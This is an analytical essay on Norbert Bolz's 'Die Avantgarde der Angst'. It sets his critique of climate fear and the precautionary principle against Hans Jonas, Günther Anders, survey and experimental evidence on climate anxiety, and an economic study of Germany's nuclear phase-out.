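# Norbert Bolz's "Die Avantgarde der Angst" and its critique of fear culture

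## The book and its quarrel with Hans Jonas

*Die Avantgarde der Angst* ("The Avant-garde of Fear") is an essay by the German media theorist Norbert Bolz about the environmental movement and the fear of technology. The Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz released it on 29 October 2020 as a small paperback of 191 pages, and it has gone through four printings. Bolz argues that concern for the environment has become a religion of fear, and that Germans lead the rest of the world in it. His diagnosis is "German Angst", the idea that Germans fear technology and catastrophe more than other nations do. The book is a polemic that argues from the history of ideas and moves quickly from quotation to verdict. The opening chapter, which sets out the thesis, contains no data of Bolz's own.

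Bolz, born in Ludwigshafen in 1953, wrote his doctoral thesis on the aesthetics of the critical theorist Theodor Adorno and worked as assistant to Jacob Taubes, a philosopher of religion in Berlin. His habilitation, the second thesis in the German system, was on philosophical extremism between the world wars and appeared as "Auszug aus der entzauberten Welt" ("Exodus from the Disenchanted World"). He left traditional philosophy in 1990 with an essay on the theory of new media, the field that made him known. *Norbert Bolz* (2017), from the Karlsruhe art and media centre ZKM, lists a lectureship at the Freie Universität Berlin until 1992, a chair in Essen until 2002 and then one at the Technische Universität Berlin. He retired from there in 2018. The publisher's page for *The Avant-garde of Fear* mixes up the two Berlin universities.

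In an interview from Bolz's Essen years, Bernhard Pörksen suggested to him that his work follows one pattern, in which modern life inflicts a wound and so awakens a need for its opposite (Pörksen, *In einer Welt der Simulation wird das Reale zur Obsession*). Bolz agreed, and said that once e-mail is normal, every handwritten letter becomes a love letter. *Die Avantgarde der Angst* applies the same pattern to religion.

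### From the fear of God to the fear of technology

Bolz starts from the sociologist Max Weber's claim that modern science "disenchanted" the world. People came to believe that they could in principle master everything by calculation, and they no longer took mysterious powers into account. Bolz argues that this atheistic society still has a deep religious need, which the environmental movement now seems to satisfy more convincingly than the Christian churches do. Archaic peoples feared the world at large and medieval Christians feared God's omnipotence, but modern people, he argues, fear their own technology, so the "fear of the Lord" has become humanity's fear of itself.

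Ecology gave this fear a set of beliefs. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel coined the word in 1866 for the study of organisms in relation to their environment, and he assumed that all phenomena are connected. Bolz thinks this picture of nature in balance easily becomes religious. People who see harmony between humanity and nature as the normal state will repeatedly find modern society out of balance, so they will always have a reason to protest and feel guilty. Bolz calls the result a political theology, meaning politics that adopts religious patterns such as guilt, prophecy, the end of the world and salvation. He names the climate activist Greta Thunberg as one of its figureheads.

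This is a claim about where the fear comes from, and it proves less than Bolz's tone suggests. A fear can resemble an older religious fear and still be a response to a real danger. People may describe a flood in the language of Genesis while the river is rising. To show that the fear is a mistake, Bolz has to show that frightened people handle technology badly.

For that he draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom he does not name in the book's first pages. Luhmann called a possible loss a risk when people trace it to their own decision, and a danger when it comes from outside. Someone who builds a house on a flood plain takes a risk, but for a child born in that house the flood is a danger. Bolz holds that modern societies owe their rationality to risk, since they estimate odds and accept some losses for the sake of a gain. Fear of a danger and the demand for safety are simpler than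 that calculation, so fear has the advantage in public debate. Bolz also speaks of the "fear communication" of protest, public speech that bases its authority on the speaker's own fear. Nobody can refute another person's statement that she is afraid. He writes that anyone who is afraid considers no risk acceptable, and that a dramatic picture of the possible damage is enough to block every calculation.

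This leads to the distinction that organises the book's view of technology, between makers ("Macher") and warners ("Mahner"). Bolz sees a latent civil war between them. The makers point out that people can judge the risks of a new technology only by getting involved with it. The warners reverse the burden of proof by demanding evidence beforehand that it can be controlled, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Bolz sides with the makers but grants that the warners' unease has a cause. Society has made itself radically dependent on technology, and in matters such as climate and energy everyone senses that the future depends on technologies that do not yet exist.

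Luhmann's distinction does not favour the makers as plainly as Bolz implies. The same power station is a risk for the company that decides to build it and a danger for the neighbours who had no say. A neighbour who refuses to weigh the odds may be bad at statistics, or may be objecting that someone else made the decision. Later generations are always in the neighbour's position, since they have no say in decisions made before their birth. Jonas, Bolz's chief opponent, was most concerned with their case.

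### What Jonas argued

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*) in 1979. Theis (2019) reconstructs its argument in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*. The argument begins with a change in what human beings can do. Earlier ethics dealt with conduct in the here and now between people who meet. It could take the existence of humanity for granted, because no human action threatened it. With modern technology, people act collectively and across the whole planet, with effects that last for generations, so they must now answer for the existence of humanity.

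Jonas drew from this a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions remain compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth (Gabriel, 2018). The difficulty is that nobody can predict such distant effects with confidence. Jonas used this uncertainty to justify a further rule, that people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

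Jonas based the rule on a limit to what anyone may gamble, rather than on pessimism. He held that no one may stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole "in the hazards of action", a phrase quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He allowed one exception: staking everything that other people have can in some circumstances be justified if it is done in their interest and to ward off the greatest evil, but not to bring about the greatest good. He argued that the great ventures of technology fall outside this exception because people undertake them to improve on what they already have, not to rescue it. Jonas therefore rules out such bets before any calculation of expected value, so a hopeful forecast can never outweigh a credible forecast of ruin, however large the promised gain.

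Jonas also meant the heuristics of fear, his method of considering the worst plausible outcome first, to help people discover what they value. He thought they recognise it when they see it threatened. He wrote that we know what is at stake only when we know *that* it is at stake. Someone who has never considered what a human being essentially is may find out by imagining a child built to a customer's order.

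Jonas's call for new taboos belongs to this second purpose. In an essay on cloning that Theis quotes, Jonas wrote that until recently the human being was the subject of technology and nature its object, but that biological engineering can make people the direct object of their own designs. The speaker who praised Jonas at the 1987 Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, the German book trade's peace prize, argued that this should give us pause because we have no standard for improving human nature. Any standard we might apply is itself a product of that nature. Jonas concluded that a world that has lost all its taboos must voluntarily set up new ones, a sentence Bolz quotes against him.

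### Anders and the inability to be afraid

Bolz also cites Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb two decades before Jonas's book. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), Anders complained that people fear too little. He called us "illiterates of fear", measured by the fear the situation calls for. He traced this to what he called the Promethean gap, in which the ability to make things has outrun the ability to imagine or feel their effects. On his account, we can kill thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn one at most. Anders told of a bomber pilot who, when an interviewer asked what had been on his mind during the flight, replied that he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders also blamed generations of belief in automatic progress, which had left people unable to conceive of a bad end.

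Bolz reads this as an instruction to learn fear again, and he is right. Anders wanted people to train their moral imagination through deliberate exercises, and admitted that this demand was violent and resembled religious practice. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he wrote that the first thought on waking should be "Atom". He also observed that the expectation of judgement and hell had once taught people to be afraid, which is very close to Bolz's own genealogy. But Anders said expressly that he did not want to revive the fear of hell. The fear he wanted should correspond "to the magnitude of the apocalyptic danger", as quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024). Such fear is proportionate to nuclear war, but it becomes what Bolz attacks when people carry it over to much smaller hazards.

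Bolz and Anders agree on one point. Bolz complains that the media industry sells the apocalypse as a commodity, and Anders had already written in 1956 that fear had become a commodity, so that everyone was talking about fear but hardly anyone was speaking from fear. Unlike Bolz, Anders concluded that all this talk concealed a lack of real fear.

### Bolz's objections

Bolz credits Jonas with exposing the structure of this way of thinking but raises several objections. One is that Jonas overloads ethics. Weber had used "responsibility" for the sober judgement of a politician who knows that every choice has drawbacks. Bolz says Jonas burdens the word with the largest object there is, the future of humanity. Jonas partly answered this in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1980), where he wrote that the old "neighbor" ethics of justice, charity and honesty still holds in daily life, and that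 the new duties concern a growing realm of collective action. He called the future of humanity the first duty of collective conduct, so no single citizen carries it alone. He also tied responsibility to control, so that people are responsible for whatever comes into their power. On that view, the burden comes from the technology, and anyone who finds it too heavy has a reason to want less power or to use it more slowly. Bolz's objection still holds in a narrower form, because somebody has to carry out a collective duty.

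Jonas separated knowledge that belongs to human nobility from mere curiosity, and declared that no legitimate interest in knowledge justifies going further with cloning. Bolz admits that most people would agree about cloning, but then asks his best question, which is who should judge the legitimacy of such interests in general. Jonas is weak here. Some critics call him an eco-authoritarian because he considered tyranny and the noble lie as means of halting an ecological crisis; his defenders reply that he meant to alarm readers into changing course while they still had a choice. But the question also applies to the makers, because if no one may object beforehand, whoever builds first decides that the risk is acceptable. Bolz had raised the same question about Adorno's critical theory in the interview with Pörksen, where he asked who says what is right and wrong, and added that people can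 go on criticising in everyday life without a theoretical foundation. By that standard, a widely shared refusal to clone human beings doesn't need a theoretical foundation either.

Bolz then claims that the whole approach ends in a will not to know, an alliance between contemplation and ignorance. This mostly misdescribes the heuristics of fear, because working out the worst outcome takes more science and more imagination. Loehr (2024), in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann*, describes the method as a way of bringing distant consequences of technology into present judgement. Jonas also did not want fear to paralyse. 배 (Bae, 2023), in *한스 요나스의 책임 윤리에서 “공포의 발견법”의 실효성 문제와 보완책*, a Korean article on whether the method works in practice, quotes him as saying that the fear he means encourages action and does not prevent it. Bae still doubts that fear is effective in ecological matters, and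 this criticism is more damaging than Bolz's because Bae shares Jonas's aims. The charge of ignorance does fit cloning, where researchers often cannot learn the answer without performing the act, so a ban on the act is also a ban on the knowledge, a consequence that Jonas accepted and Bolz does not.

The charge of religion has better support in the texts. Jonas wrote that a duty towards people who do not yet exist might be impossible to justify without religion. He also asked whether any ethics could restrain our powers unless we restored the category of the holy, a question that Bolz reports as a demand. Jonas's own solution was metaphysical. He argued that nature contains purposes, as when a cat lies in wait for a mouse to eat it, and that purposes imply values, which place a claim on us. Theis, a sympathetic commentator, considers this metaphysical and implicitly theological foundation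 the most problematic part of the theory. But a reader can reject the foundation and keep the rule about total stakes, since plenty of people without any metaphysics would refuse to risk the human race for an improvement.

The disagreement is then about which technologies the rule covers. The rule is easy to justify for nuclear war, but much harder to justify for a technology whose worst failure would stay local. Applying it there stretches it far beyond threats to humanity's existence. Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil also weakens the case for a blanket refusal. If a society needs new technologies to escape a climate catastrophe, as Bolz suggests, their makers can claim to be averting a disaster and not merely making improvements.

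Bolz presents the voluntary taboo and the heuristics of fear as the core of the green movement's political theology. Jonas's book became a standard work for German environmentalists, but Theis adds that they read it selectively. We can learn little from Jonas's metaphysics about what marchers fear or whether their fear works like a religious faith.

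## Climate protest as a religion of fear

Bolz thinks the green movement filled the gap left by revolutionary socialism. In the 1960s and 1970s, he writes, the "consciousness industry" produced revolutionary class consciousness, and it has since switched from red to green. In his view, nature has replaced the proletariat as the victim of oppression, insult and exploitation, and people now wait for the climate catastrophe as they once waited for the revolution and the classless society. Those whose hopes of redemption failed turned back to the creation, which they now call the "environment". Reds and greens share what the philosopher Odo Marquard called a ravenous hunger for the state of emergency.

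Bolz considers the green belief far more stable than the red one, apparently because nature has replaced workers as the victim. Workers could disown the people who spoke in their name by voting for another party, but nature cannot.

Bolz then draws on the sociology of religion to argue that the threat of the end makes people anxious about their own salvation, so they look for something to do. His examples range from throwing bombs and freeing battery hens to skipping school and sorting household rubbish. He calls the result a movement of penitence whose apocalypse comes adorned with scientific footnotes. They also find the threat flattering. A human life is short and the world goes on without it, but people who expect the end soon can believe that the decisive event will happen in their own lifetime. Max Weber had observed this expectation in the age of the ancient Jewish prophets. Its political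 drawback is that everything else becomes unimportant if the end is close.

News media spread the mood because it sells. On Bolz's account, journalists use "catastrophe" as an inflated word for risk. German engineers used the term GAU for the worst accident a plant must be designed to withstand, and reporters soon escalated it to "Super-GAU". Later headlines support his point. When fish died en masse in the river Oder in 2022, *Der Spiegel* ran the title "Das ist die Apokalypse" ("This is the apocalypse"). The Marburg theologians Klünder and Saß (2023) open *Apokalyptik*, their study of such language, with this example, and add that mass media ignore a warning unless it has some drama. Readers can therefore learn little from the inflated word about how large or small the danger is.

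### The Davos speech

Bolz's terms are easy to apply to Greta Thunberg's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, though his opening chapter does not discuss it. Thunberg told the audience that she did not want their hope. "I want you to panic," she said, in a passage that the theologian Rosenberger quotes at length in *Banges Hoffen*. She wanted her listeners to feel the fear she felt every day, and then to act as they would if their house were on fire.

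Thunberg's speech is fear communication in Bolz's sense. She treats her own daily fear as the standard and moves directly from fear to action, without comparing costs. Klur (2022), in *Extinction is Bad for Economy*, sees the speech as the moment when Thunberg came to represent a generation that expects catastrophe where earlier ones expected progress. Her German publisher then used the demand for panic as the title of her collected speeches, a clear example of the selling of the apocalypse that Bolz criticizes.

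But Thunberg ended the passage with "Because it is." She was making a factual claim, that the house is on fire, which other people can check. Panic is poor advice in a burning house, but a warning of fire is still correct if there is one. Bolz analyses the alarm without examining whether it is justified.

### Whether the resemblance matters

Critics have published little about the book. Web searches found no signed review in the large German-language newspapers, on the radio or in scholarly journals. The publisher's page has only one press quotation, an unsigned line from SwissTimes that calls the book "truly stirring". Klünder and Saß, writing on the same subject three years later, do not list it in their bibliography. The most useful tests of its argument come from people who were not writing about Bolz.

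In his essay *Neo-Gnostiker*, published some months before Bolz's book, the anthropologist Karl-Heinz Kohl (2020) draws more parallels between the climate movement and religion than Bolz does. He compares the Friday strikes to the Sabbath, since both set one day of the week apart, and vegan food to the dietary laws of Leviticus, since both mark who belongs. In his account, people track their carbon footprint like a register of sins and pay companies such as Atmosfair to offset their flights, much as Catholics once bought indulgences. He argues that Thunberg fits Weber's type of the charismatic prophet, and that when she interprets research for politicians she resembles the twelve-year-old Jesus among the scholars in the Temple.

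Kohl does not share Bolz's conclusion. He writes that the messages people convey in these inherited forms are rational and match the current state of research. He still doubts that conjuring up an imminent apocalypse helps anyone plan sensibly, and he thinks today's fear of the future also has other causes, such as the digital revolution and the crisis of Western democracies.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and benzene does have that structure. A belief's origin matters, however, if someone holds the belief only because she needs to, and would keep it whatever the temperature records showed. She then has no good reason for it, even if she is right.

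An argument of that kind could succeed against an individual marcher, but it does not bear on the warming itself. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, long before there was a green movement that could have needed the result. The movement later formed around the science.

Bolz should also explain how to recognise a sound warning. He accepts that real catastrophes happen, since he complains that a society afraid of risk can no longer respond to them sensibly. But anyone who warns of a grave and avoidable harm will trace it to human conduct, set a time limit and ask people to change, and Bolz treats these features as religious. Chemists did all three in the 1970s when they correctly warned that spray cans were destroying the ozone layer.

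Even hindsight does not always show whether a warning was right. Klünder and Saß describe modern doom warnings as self-defeating prophecies, made so that they will not come true. Rosenberger uses the prophet Jonah to illustrate the problem, following a reading by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Jonah announces the fall of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, God spares the city, and Jonah looks like a fool. German newspapers announced the death of the forests in the early 1980s. The forests are still there, and people still argue over whether sulphur filters saved them or the forecast was wrong.

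Repeating apocalyptic warnings also does harm. In *Apocalyptic Narratives* (2021), the sociologist Hauke Riesch compares climate forecasts with evangelical end-time stories, but insists that a shared narrative frame does not make their contents equal. According to *Bücher zur Apokalypse II* (Nitzke, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023), he also warns that the frame makes new risks look familiar. People have heard "unprecedented" so often that the word no longer alarms them even when it is accurate.

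### What the climate science supports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, completed its latest full assessment in 2023. It found that human activities have unequivocally warmed the planet, by about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the decade to 2020, and that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change. The policies governments had adopted by the end of 2020 would lead to roughly 3.2°C of warming by 2100. The panel also found that any further warming increases the damage, and that deep cuts in emissions would noticeably slow warming within about two decades.

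These findings justify serious fear, but they do not identify a point after which it is too late to act. Some activists went further than their source. Thunberg told her Davos audience that, according to the IPCC, less than twelve years remained before people could no longer undo their mistakes. In its 2018 report, the panel had made the narrower claim that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Even if warming exceeds 1.5°C, each further tenth of a degree is still worth preventing.

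Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, a forecast the IPCC has not made.

The exaggeration has reached ordinary opinion. Researchers questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than half considered humanity doomed. APuZ (2025), the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, reports the figure in an article by the psychologist Stephan Heinzel and five co-authors. Nothing in the assessments supports that belief. Bolz's account of a hunger for the end could explain why people believe more than the evidence warrants, but misunderstanding a deadline would also explain it and requires fewer assumptions.

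### Whether climate fear is misplaced

Heinzel and co-authors defend climate anxiety, which they define as lasting fear or worry about the consequences of the climate crisis. They argue in APuZ that it is a fitting response to a proven threat, not a mental disorder, and they find it more troubling when people do not worry at all. Their argument justifies worry, but not the conviction that humanity is finished, which is a poorly supported factual belief.

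Some figures in the same survey are hard to reconcile with Bolz's argument. If the fear came mainly from an unmet religious need in the affluent West, young people in rich, secular countries should worry most. The table shows the share who were very or extremely worried.

| Country | Very or extremely worried |
|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% |
| India | 68% |
| Brazil | 67% |
| United States | 46% |
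| Finland | 44% |

Worry about climate change is highest in the Philippines, a devoutly Catholic country that typhoons strike every year, and lowest in Finland. The likely reason, given in APuZ, is that people in the global South feel the effects more and have less money to cope with them. Germany was not among the ten countries, so the figures cannot be used to test Bolz's claim that Germans lead the world in fear. But they count against the idea that climate fear is mainly a substitute for lost religion.

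Fear does not motivate the whole climate movement. The Swedish sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn interviewed activists at international climate negotiations and in Sweden and Japan. They distinguish three strands, as summarised by Nitzke and colleagues. Activists in an older strand hope to reconcile nature with economic growth, for example through a Green New Deal. A second strand took shape after the Second World War and mobilises people through fear of a future catastrophe. Activists in the newest strand believe the catastrophe has already begun and act out of grief and anger. Bolz describes the second strand well but treats it as the whole movement.

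### What frightening messages do

Thunberg's speech rests on a psychological assumption, that fear makes people act. Bolz assumes that fear makes them stop thinking. Experiments bear on both.

Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 papers with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In the typical experiment, some participants received a frightening message, often about health, others received a mild one or none, and researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The frightening messages shifted these measures by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired.

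Most of those messages asked for something that protects the person who does it, such as a medical check-up. One person's effort to protect the climate, however, barely changes that person's own risk. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested this case on 59,440 people in 63 countries, who were randomly assigned to one of eleven short interventions or a control group. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in a doom-and-gloom style. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also gave participants the tedious task of picking out certain numbers from pages of digits, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

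The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven interventions got people to do more of the tedious task, and several, including the gloomy message, led people to do less.

This experiment is the best evidence for Bolz's view of the media. Frightening material spreads because people like to pass it on and doing so takes no effort. The result also fits his suspicion that much protest is expression. But the experiment measured how a few minutes of reading affected people's behaviour on a dull task right afterwards. Someone who has been afraid for years may behave differently.

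Surveys of such people suggest the opposite. According to APuZ, most studies find that people with more climate anxiety report more climate-friendly behaviour and more protest. The link weakens somewhat when anxiety is very strong but stays positive, so the theory that great fear paralyses people has found no support. One recent study found that anxiety together with confidence predicts activism best. Heinzel and colleagues concede that many of these studies are weak. Researchers often measure anxiety with a single question, and they cannot always tell whether fear leads people to engage or engagement makes them afraid. The randomised experiment is better evidence about cause and the surveys about lasting fear, but neither gives Thunberg much reason to prefer panic to fear accompanied by a plan.

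### Theologians on the end of the world

The theologians Klünder and Saß point out that ancient apocalyptic texts had three steps: the present world, its destruction, and a new world made by God. The Book of Daniel, for example, consoled a persecuted people with the promise that the empires would fall and the just would rise. Modern warnings lack the third step, and the literary scholar Klaus Vondung calls them "docked" apocalypses, a term taken from the docking of a dog's tail. Bolz finds a promise of salvation in the threat of climate catastrophe, but most climate activists don't expect a new Jerusalem and would be content for the present world to continue.

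Klünder and Saß also discuss the gap between a lifetime and the time of the world, which the philosopher Hans Blumenberg analysed. Blumenberg thought that some people cannot bear that the world will outlast them and would like it to end when they do. His extreme example was Hitler in 1945. The two theologians find that this motive explains little about climate warnings, because the people who give such warnings want the world to outlast them. Bolz could reply that he means something milder, the thrill of living at the decisive moment, which a person can enjoy while sincerely trying to prevent the disaster.

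The theologian Rosenberger recalls that Christianity long misused an exaggerated fear of hell, and he does not want that repeated. He still defends apocalyptic speech, because scientists have calculated today's scenarios and largely traced their causes. He wants a way of speaking that moves people without deceiving them. Dupuy proposes that people treat the catastrophe as certain, since they never fully believe a probability. Rosenberger finds this too cerebral and prefers a story by Günther Anders, in which Noah has warned of the flood a hundred times and nobody has come to help. Noah then puts on sackcloth and says the prayer for the dead over his neighbours, who will have drowned by the day after tomorrow. Soon afterwards people arrive to help him build the ark.

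The story is moving, and it also shows the weakness of the method. Noah knew the flood was coming, but a preacher without that knowledge could stage the same scene and draw the same crowd. Rosenberger compares the story with the view of the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that believing the course of events can't be changed makes people passive, and that human dignity lies partly in enduring uncertainty. Jaspers's view is closer to the IPCC's findings and to Bolz's own praise of calculated risk.

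Klünder and Saß want politicians to turn vague anxiety into fear of something definite, because people can act against a definite threat. They consider panic dangerous for a democracy because people who think only one thing matters tend to become authoritarian towards everyone who lives differently, and to choose remedies without asking what new problems these will cause. This view is close to Bolz's, although Klünder and Saß think fear of climate change makes sense and is compatible with democratic politics.

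Rosenberger concludes that fear and hope will not be enough, and that governments must also put a price on environmental damage and subsidise ways of avoiding it. A carbon price makes people do the calculation that Bolz says frightened people refuse to do.

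## The precautionary principle after Chernobyl, Fukushima and BSE

Bolz thinks that fear has also entered the law, through the precautionary principle. In its ordinary form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against a possible serious harm. Bolz prefers the economist Thomas Schelling's summary, which is never to do anything for the first time. He argues that the principle reverses the burden of proof, lets a vivid picture of harm block calculation, and stops people from weighing one risk against another. He calls Germany's reaction to Fukushima the clearest proof that a society that follows this rule cannot respond sensibly to a real catastrophe.

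### What the texts require

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes it in full. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". None of Bolz's complaints applies to this version. It does not mention the burden of proof, and deciding whether a measure is cost-effective requires comparing what it costs with what it achieves.

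The Commission's rules are stricter than Bolz's account suggests. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. The first condition excludes what Bolz calls "the danger of the not yet recognised danger". Any measure must be proportionate and open to revision, and must not aim at zero risk. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and the Commission accepts that doing nothing may be the right answer.

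Bolz is partly right about the burden of proof. In the European Union, manufacturers must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, the European Commission allows the burden to be shifted to manufacturers case by case, but rejects this as a general rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no agreed definition of the precautionary principle, but reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

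Bolz could have found better material in the same communication. The Commission gives health more weight than economic considerations, wants officials to take account of minority views from reputable scientists, and treats the acceptable level of risk as a political question. These positions give a nervous minister wide discretion. Garnett and Parsons, in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe the principle as a basis for action when uncertainty prevents a full cost-benefit analysis. This also creates a logical difficulty, because officials must weigh costs and benefits without the figures they need to do so.

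Bolz also cites paragraph 186 of *Laudato si*, Pope Francis's (2015) encyclical on the environment. It says that people should halt or modify a project if objective information suggests serious and irreversible damage, even without indisputable proof. This reverses the burden of proof, Francis writes, so those who propose the project must show conclusively that it will do no serious harm. Bolz reads him correctly. Francis's reason, as the National Catholic Reporter quotes it, is that the people most exposed to a hazard are often the least able to collect evidence about it. This is a good answer to the makers, since they usually own the laboratories.

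Even so, two paragraphs earlier Francis had asked for a comparison of the risks and benefits of the possible alternatives, and had denied that he opposed all innovation. He objected to using financial calculation as the only guide, and complained that people who raise such questions are accused of irrationally obstructing progress. His remark that halfway measures "simply delay the inevitable disaster" is closer to the apocalyptic tone that Bolz dislikes.

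Bolz's complaints therefore apply to a strong version of the principle, under which nobody may use a technology until its makers have proved it safe, and he writes as if this were the only version.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the strong version of the principle more carefully than Bolz. He argues that it cannot guide anyone, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who may permit only what is proven safe cannot permit a nuclear power station, the coal-fired station that would replace it, or the power cuts that would follow if she refused both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. They also stop asking how likely an outcome is when it is frightening enough.

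The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) made the same point about energy policy in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute in Washington. They wrote that people replace whatever they abandon out of precaution with something else, which may also be risky.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In his version, a regulator must first state how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify precaution. She must then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If a mere possibility of disaster is enough to ban nuclear power, and the ban could lead to disaster through greater use of coal, the standard is too loose, and she must tighten it until it no longer rules out both options. Among the precautions that pass, she should choose the least costly.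 This keeps the principle from forbidding every option, but it requires the comparison of risks that Bolz and Sunstein want. A defender who accepts Steel's version must also accept that a particular precaution may fail the test.

### Calculation and ruin

Bolz treats calculation as supporting the makers, but it can support either side. Suppose a technology will save 1,000 lives and has a 1 per cent chance of killing 20,000 people. The expected loss is 200 lives, so a regulator who compares expected losses with expected gains accepts the technology. If a failure would kill 200,000, the expected loss is 2,000 lives and she rejects it. She can do so without being frightened, because the calculation includes how bad the worst case would be.

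The calculation also needs a probability, which for a new technology is often a guess. If the chance of killing 20,000 people might be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the expected loss is between 20 and 2,000 lives. The verdict changes at 5 per cent, which is within that range, so the calculation can't settle the question. A precautionary rule offers a way to decide when the probability is this uncertain.

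Averages also mislead when a loss is final. Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk of irreversible ruin 100 times has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving (0.99^100), though each gamble may look attractive by itself. Gains from later trials can make up for an ordinary accident, but ruin prevents any later trials. This gives Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence a mathematical basis that does not depend on his metaphysics.

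The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits his version of the principle to cases somewhat like this one. He applies it where people cannot rely on the probabilities, care relatively little about the extra gains they could make, and face a possible outcome they could not accept.

The makers can reply that the figure of 37 per cent applies only if the risk stays the same, whereas engineers learn from experience. If each successful trial halves the risk of the next, the chance of surviving all 100 rises to about 98 per cent. This is the strongest argument for Bolz's view that people can judge a technology's risks only by getting involved with it. It holds as long as the early failures are small enough to learn from.

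Nuclear power stations meet that condition. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who popularized the ruin argument in 2014, used it against genetically modified crops but considered the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. A reactor accident can ruin a region but not humanity, so the risks of nuclear power should be compared in the ordinary way with those of other fuels.

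### Chernobyl

Bolz recalls that the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident caused panic in Germany while Germany's immediate neighbours hardly noticed it. He writes that the world ended in Freiburg while life went on as usual a few kilometres away in France. He is wrong to call the accident a "Fast-GAU", just short of the worst case that engineers plan for. The explosion destroyed the reactor and spread radioactive material across Europe, which no designer had provided for, so "Super-GAU", the word he mocks, is accurate.

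The Germans were also reacting to real contamination. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) notes that the fallout affected much of the country. Rain brought down most of it in the south, above all in Bavaria, where some wild boar were still too contaminated to sell decades later. Most people received only a small dose, so the fear was larger than the harm. But German authorities made the danger hard to judge by setting conflicting limits. The federal government allowed 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine in a litre of milk, and the state of Hesse allowed 20.

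In France, the head of the radiation protection service saw no danger to health, and the agriculture ministry announced on 6 May that distance had spared the country entirely. Fallout had in fact reached eastern France, and the French later joked about a cloud that had stopped at the border. Bolz considers only one explanation for why people in Alsace stayed calm, which is that they were more sensible than people in Freiburg. They may instead have stayed calm because officials had told them there was nothing to worry about.

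### Germany after Fukushima

Bolz calls the German reaction to Fukushima "singular", which is true of its speed. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Japanese plant on 11 March 2011, and within days Angela Merkel's government took eight older reactors off the grid for testing. About 250,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power in the days and weeks after the accident. By the end of May the government had decided to close those eight reactors permanently and the other nine by 2022, but the last three ran until April 2023.

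The direction was less unusual. Gerhard Schröder's government had already negotiated a complete phase-out around 2000. Merkel's government had only recently extended the reactors' lives, so in 2011 it returned to roughly the old timetable. The Swiss government also decided in spring 2011 not to replace its reactors, and Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power by a huge majority that June. Jarvis and colleagues also list Belgium and Spain among the countries with phase-out policies in 2020. Japan itself had shut every reactor by May 2012.

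Bolz's charge that frightened people do not weigh one risk against another is better supported. Jarvis and colleagues tried to work out what would have happened if Germany had kept the reactors running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices, then used it to predict each plant's output from 2010 to 2017 with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the closures' effect.

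Nuclear production was on average 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 per cent, lower than it would otherwise have been. Hard-coal plants replaced more than half of this, and gas plants and imports supplied most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year. The economists calculated that soot and other pollutants from the plants caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from those deaths.

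The phase-out saved about $0.2 billion a year through lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. It would have broken even only if Germany had otherwise faced a 33 per cent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 21 years. The economists cite an estimate that the chance of such an accident anywhere in the world is 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If those were as safe as average, its own chance over 21 years was at most about 1 per cent.

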